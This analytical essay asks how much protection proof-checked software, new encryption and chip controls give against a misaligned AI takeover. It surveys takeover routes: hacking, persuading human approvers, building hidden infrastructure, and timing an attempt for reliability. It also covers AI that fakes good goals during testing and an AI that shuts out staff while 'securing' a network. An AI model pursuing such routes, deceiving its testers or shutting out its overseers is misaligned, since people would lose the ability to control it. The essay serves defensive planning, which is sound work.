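A proof about a program assumes that the computer does what its designers say. In some memory chips, electrical interference lets a program change data it has no permission to touch, even though the program's logic contains no mistake. Omohundro uses this example himself and concludes that the mathematical model has to include the physics of the chip. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or backdoor. He expects such proofs to need continual physical inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

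Many proofs also assume that nobody can break the cryptography a program uses. DeepMind's proof for Signal, for example, takes some basic cryptographic components on trust. That assumption looked less safe after 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws belong to the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them.

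A proof that relied on this mathematics is still valid, because each line follows from the one before. But the system's owners had been less safe than they believed, possibly for decades. They also cannot tell whether they are affected, because the companies have restricted access to the findings and have not named the methods involved.

The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, for encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Three government bodies had already said on 2 December that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that on the same day the National Security Agency called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing,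 a "significant threat". Both descriptions can be right if the danger is serious but some way off. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and no repair will protect what they have already copied.

Outsiders cannot check the companies' reassurance, so what the companies do is useful evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner. This suggests that they expect neither a disaster this month nor several safe years.

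*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials had to explain this without causing panic or helping attackers. The earlier warnings had confused even cybersecurity experts, and the price of Bitcoin had plunged. One American official assured the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

The replacement encryption also rests on mathematical assumptions. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that five days before the joint statement, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The method was far from practical, and Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said it did not improve on known attacks against the standards themselves. But Anthropic said it was now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. The joint statement describes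 the two sets of findings as unrelated.

According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude had also helped to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, but that the AES result is harder to confirm, because even a machine-checked proof depends on how people stated the theorem.

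Some encryption is secure without any unproved assumption about what is hard to compute. If two people share a random key as long as their message, keep it secret and use it only once, no attacker, however intelligent, can recover the message from the encrypted text. They still have to exchange the key safely beforehand, which is impractical for most of the internet. Omohundro regrets that researchers have put so little of this kind of cryptography into use. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommends an easier precaution, combining several schemes so that an attacker has to break all of them.

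### Systems that nobody has proved

Verified software protects only the people who run it. In October 2026, newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, led to a surge in hacking in the same week that Anthropic and Theorem announced their proofs for 123 libraries. Häggström (2026), in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, called those days probably the worst for cybersecurity that the world had ever seen.

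A security specialist with 25 years of experience wrote in an online discussion of formal verification that it is much easier to go round a strong system than through it. A skilled team hired to test an organisation's defences will almost always get full control if it has enough time and no artificial restrictions. Often it doesn't need an unknown bug, because somebody has left a password in an unprotected file or switched off an inconvenient safeguard. An attacker can try the weakest system first, so defenders have to protect nearly everything.

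As an invented example, suppose an organisation has 200 systems, and each unverified one has an independent 20% chance of containing a flaw an attacker can use. If engineers have perfectly verified 190 of them, the attacker still has an 89% chance of finding a way in through the other ten. With 198 verified, the chance is 36%. Most of the benefit comes from verifying the last few systems, which are likely to be the oldest and the hardest to replace.

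The specialist also explained why companies often neglect security. A firm that does the work properly might take at least twice as long and spend at least twice as much, and by then a careless competitor has won the market. Customers can't easily tell the two products apart, since both firms claim to take security seriously. Cheap AI-written proofs weaken the cost argument, but they help less with a hospital's ten-year-old scanner whose manufacturer no longer exists.

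The switch to post-quantum encryption gives a better idea of how long a known repair can take. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency advises large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035. An American executive order has brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Some equipment has cryptography built into the hardware, so its owners will have to buy new machines. The NSA wants agencies to isolate and monitor anything they cannot repair immediately, which is sensible but may cut the connection that made the equipment useful.

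People also have to keep a proved system in the condition the proof describes. Omohundro thought better-verified machinery might prevent accidents like the one in 2024, when a ship lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A commenter replied that engineers must design a safe ship, managers must keep its safety features, shipwrights must follow the plans and crews must follow the manuals. Proof helps mainly with the design. Omohundro agreed about the present but expects robots to eventually do much of this work under formal rules that cover manufacture and maintenance.

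### People, and routes that need no hacking

A proof can guarantee that a program opens a file only for an authorised user, but not that the user has a good reason to open it. An AI might manipulate that user. Requiring two people to approve an action can reduce this danger, though an AI may be able to persuade both. Engineers cannot write a specification that forbids persuasion. Dickson observes that even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and whether it does depends on who sees it and what they already believe.

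Other routes do not require an AI to break in. Goedecke notes that companies are setting up automated laboratories in the hope that AI will make medical discoveries. An AI running such a laboratory would not have to break in to engineer a disease. Bug-free computers would also not stop the AIs in Alexander's waiting route or Christiano's 2019 story, because people willingly put those AIs in charge.

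A participant in the discussion of Dickson's critique pointed out that a misaligned AI might also leave existing infrastructure alone and build its own somewhere hidden. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. He said his designs for a safe world require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and the period before it exists is the most dangerous. Proofs alone are therefore not enough for his plan, which also needs almost every government and company to cooperate.

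### How much time a fix buys

If a fix closes the easiest route, a misaligned AI has to wait until it is capable enough for the next one. The extra time depends on how much harder that route is, how fast AI improves and how long people take to install the fix. The numbers in the following illustration are not forecasts.

Suppose AI has just become capable of taking over by breaking into computers, verified software would close that route completely, and the next route needs eight times the capability. AI would reach the next route after three doublings, which takes 12 months if capability doubles every four months, or 21 months if it doubles every seven. The first route stays open until the software is installed, so the time gained is 12 or 21 months minus the installation time.

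| Time to install the fix | Protection if capability doubles every 4 months | Protection if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 21 months |
| 7 months, about as long as Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves to replace their encryption | 5 months | 14 months |
| 18 months | None | 3 months |
| 4 years, roughly the time left before the American federal deadline of 2030 | None | None |

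"None" means there is no period in which both routes are closed to the AI. The fix would still be worth having against criminals and weaker AIs. Starting earlier also helps, because any work finished before AI can use the first route is not subtracted from the total. A fix that takes four years from now would provide even one year of protection only if the next route needed about 380 times the capability, assuming capability doubles every seven months, or more than 32,000 times if it doubles every four.

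The two doubling times come from METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete in terms of how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. Progress may now be faster than either figure implies, because METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the 12 months in the illustration would become six, and a seven-month installation would finish too late.

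METR's figure is also for tasks that an AI completes half the time. In the 2025 study, the tasks that an AI could complete 80% of the time were about five times shorter. An AI that would get only one attempt at a takeover might wait until it was that reliable. At the same rates of improvement, a fivefold gain takes about nine or 16 months, depending on the rate, so a disagreement about how cautious the AI would be can matter almost as much as a disagreement about which route is next.

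No single number describes capability, because an AI can be excellent at mathematics and hacking but poor at laboratory work. Robots and factories also improve more slowly than software. A route becomes available only when the AI has everything it needs. Suppose the next route requires eight times the planning ability, which doubles every four months, and four times the skill with physical equipment, which doubles every year. The AI will be able to plan well enough in 12 months but will need 24 to handle the equipment. This supports people who, like Kaveh, expect physical obstacles to slow an AI down.

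The next route might also need no extra capability, in which case closing the first gains no time. An AI good enough to break into a company may already be good enough to persuade one of its employees. So even experts who know exactly how well a fix works may have little idea how long it will protect anyone.

### Defenders get AI too

The illustration assumes that defenders install one fix and then make no further improvements. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University, expects them to keep improving. Attackers and defenders already compete to find unknown flaws in software, to exploit or repair them. Barak thinks this contest would continue with powerful AI on both sides and would not necessarily shift in the attackers' favour. Verified software might help the defenders, but his argument does not depend on it.

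Barak's view can change the result a good deal. Suppose that attackers' capability doubles every four months, while improving defences double the capability an attack requires every six months. In a year, attackers gain three doublings and the requirement rises by two, so the gap narrows by only one doubling. Closing an eightfold gap, which is three doublings, would take three years instead of the one year it would take if defences didn't improve. If both sides improved equally fast, the attackers would never close it.

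This is most plausible for hacking, where finding a flaw and repairing it take similar skills. An August 2026 Insurance Journal story quotes a letter in which technology companies called for decisive use of the "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that had built up for years. The trouble with PHP came two months later. AI may find a flaw in seconds, but thousands of website owners then have to install the repair. It is even less clear how AI would make people harder to deceive at the same pace, or how quickly it could improve the air in every building.

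Barak's argument also depends on defenders having AI that works for them. One critic argued that this is difficult even if people give AI only short-term jobs, since short-term goals can be hard to specify too. For example, an AI told to "make this network secure" might satisfy any written version of that goal by shutting out the staff.

### Whether talk of extinction harms security

Zack Korman, a security engineer whose company uses AI to monitor AI agents, objects to the emphasis on extinction. He once feared extinction himself, after reading Nick Bostrom at Oxford, but he said in a debate with Shapira that the focus on it "is going to get people killed". He expects AI to cause serious security failures that fall well short of extinction, each of which would give people a chance to learn and, if necessary, to stop.

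Other security specialists have similar complaints. Marcus Hutchins, who helped slow the WannaCry attack of 2017, made a video arguing that people who predict doom are distorting priorities in cybersecurity, according to Shapira. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, objected that no cybersecurity or incident-response experts were in the room when senators heard about extinction that September. Lee also proposed testing how far people believe the warnings by asking who was cashing in their retirement savings. This is a poor test, because someone with a 10% chance of dying within a decade still has a 90% chance of needing the money. The complaint about who was invited is better, since security experts deal with many of the steps in a takeover story every day.

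Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that extinction warnings distract the public from other harms, but they did not study managers who control security budgets. A manager who concludes that no defence could hold a superintelligence might see less point in isolating and watching today's agents, even though those measures would stop many of them. Writers can avoid encouraging this mistake by saying which AI they mean, as Hubinger did.

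Korman expected survivable failures, and he was largely right about 2026. The Hugging Face break-in and the attacks on PHP were serious, and neither ended in catastrophe. But such failures help only if somebody makes changes in response. Shapira said he could not see anyone with a big red button for all the AI companies. Korman answered that another company might notice the danger and warn OpenAI, and that President Trump could then order a drone strike. A strike might stop an AI that runs in a few known buildings. It would be much less useful if copies were running in many countries or if, as Christiano fears, people could not agree to act.

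Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, take a position that practical and pessimistic readers could both accept. According to the Hungarian news site Origo, they propose four layers of defence. Developers should try to give AI goals that don't conflict with people's interests. They should also isolate and monitor it to limit what it can do if that fails. Companies and public services should use AI to detect and resist attacks, and everyone should prepare to restore vital systems after a successful one.

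This plan has the advantage that no layer has to be perfect. A proof that covers only part of a system can still be useful in the second or third layer. But the layers are not fully independent. An AI that pretends to have good goals during testing has defeated the first layer, and if defenders then use it to guard their networks, it may defeat the third as well. Recovery also requires people to still control enough power, communications and equipment to rebuild. It suits a blackout better than a takeover, after which an AI could prevent the repairs.

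### Shared steps and the use of time

Engineers can use mathematical proof to make a narrow fix or to block a step that many routes share. A proof that an image decoder has no memory errors closes one way into the computers that run it. Omohundro gives priority to the hardware that runs AI, because proven controls there could limit an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself. Many routes require more computing power or extra copies, regardless of the weapon used.

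| Measure | What it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs for widely used libraries | Break-ins through those libraries | Other software, deceived staff, routes without hacking |
| New encryption | Attacks on the weakened mathematics | Data that adversaries have already copied |
| Signed approval for DNA orders | Engineered disease made on machines with the check | Robots, political manipulation, older machines |
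| Proven controls on AI chips | Routes that need more copies or computing power | Harm by AIs that people run willingly |
| A reliable way to give AI the intended goals | Every route that begins with misalignment | Deliberate misuse by people |

Blocking a step that several routes share usually delays an AI longer than blocking one route, because the AI can't get around it by switching weapons. But chip controls can fail too, and delay alone doesn't improve the AI's goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if an AI can use some open route before researchers have learned to give it the intended goals, and close to zero if they learn first. If each year of serious research has a 20% chance of success, one extra year would reduce the risk from 40% to 32%, and three extra months would reduce it to about 38%. If companies spent the year only on making AI more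 capable, the risk would stay at 40%.

Relief could even shorten the delay. If a company thought its computers were now secure and sped up its work, so that capability doubled every three months instead of four, the 12 months in the earlier illustration would shrink to nine. Gilbert White saw a similar effect with levees, where people felt safe enough to build behind them.

Besides research on goals, the best use of the time would be to make a longer delay possible. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026). Governments would need ways to check that companies and rival countries were keeping to a pause, and Christiano wants the companies to secure their models against theft first. Verified software could help with both, for example by protecting the files that contain a model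 or the devices that record what a data centre is doing.

Such tools take time to design, and governments may not want them until something has gone badly wrong. Omohundro expected the world to rebuild its infrastructure only after large attacks by AI, so he thought the most useful thing anyone could do was to prepare detailed plans before people began to demand them.
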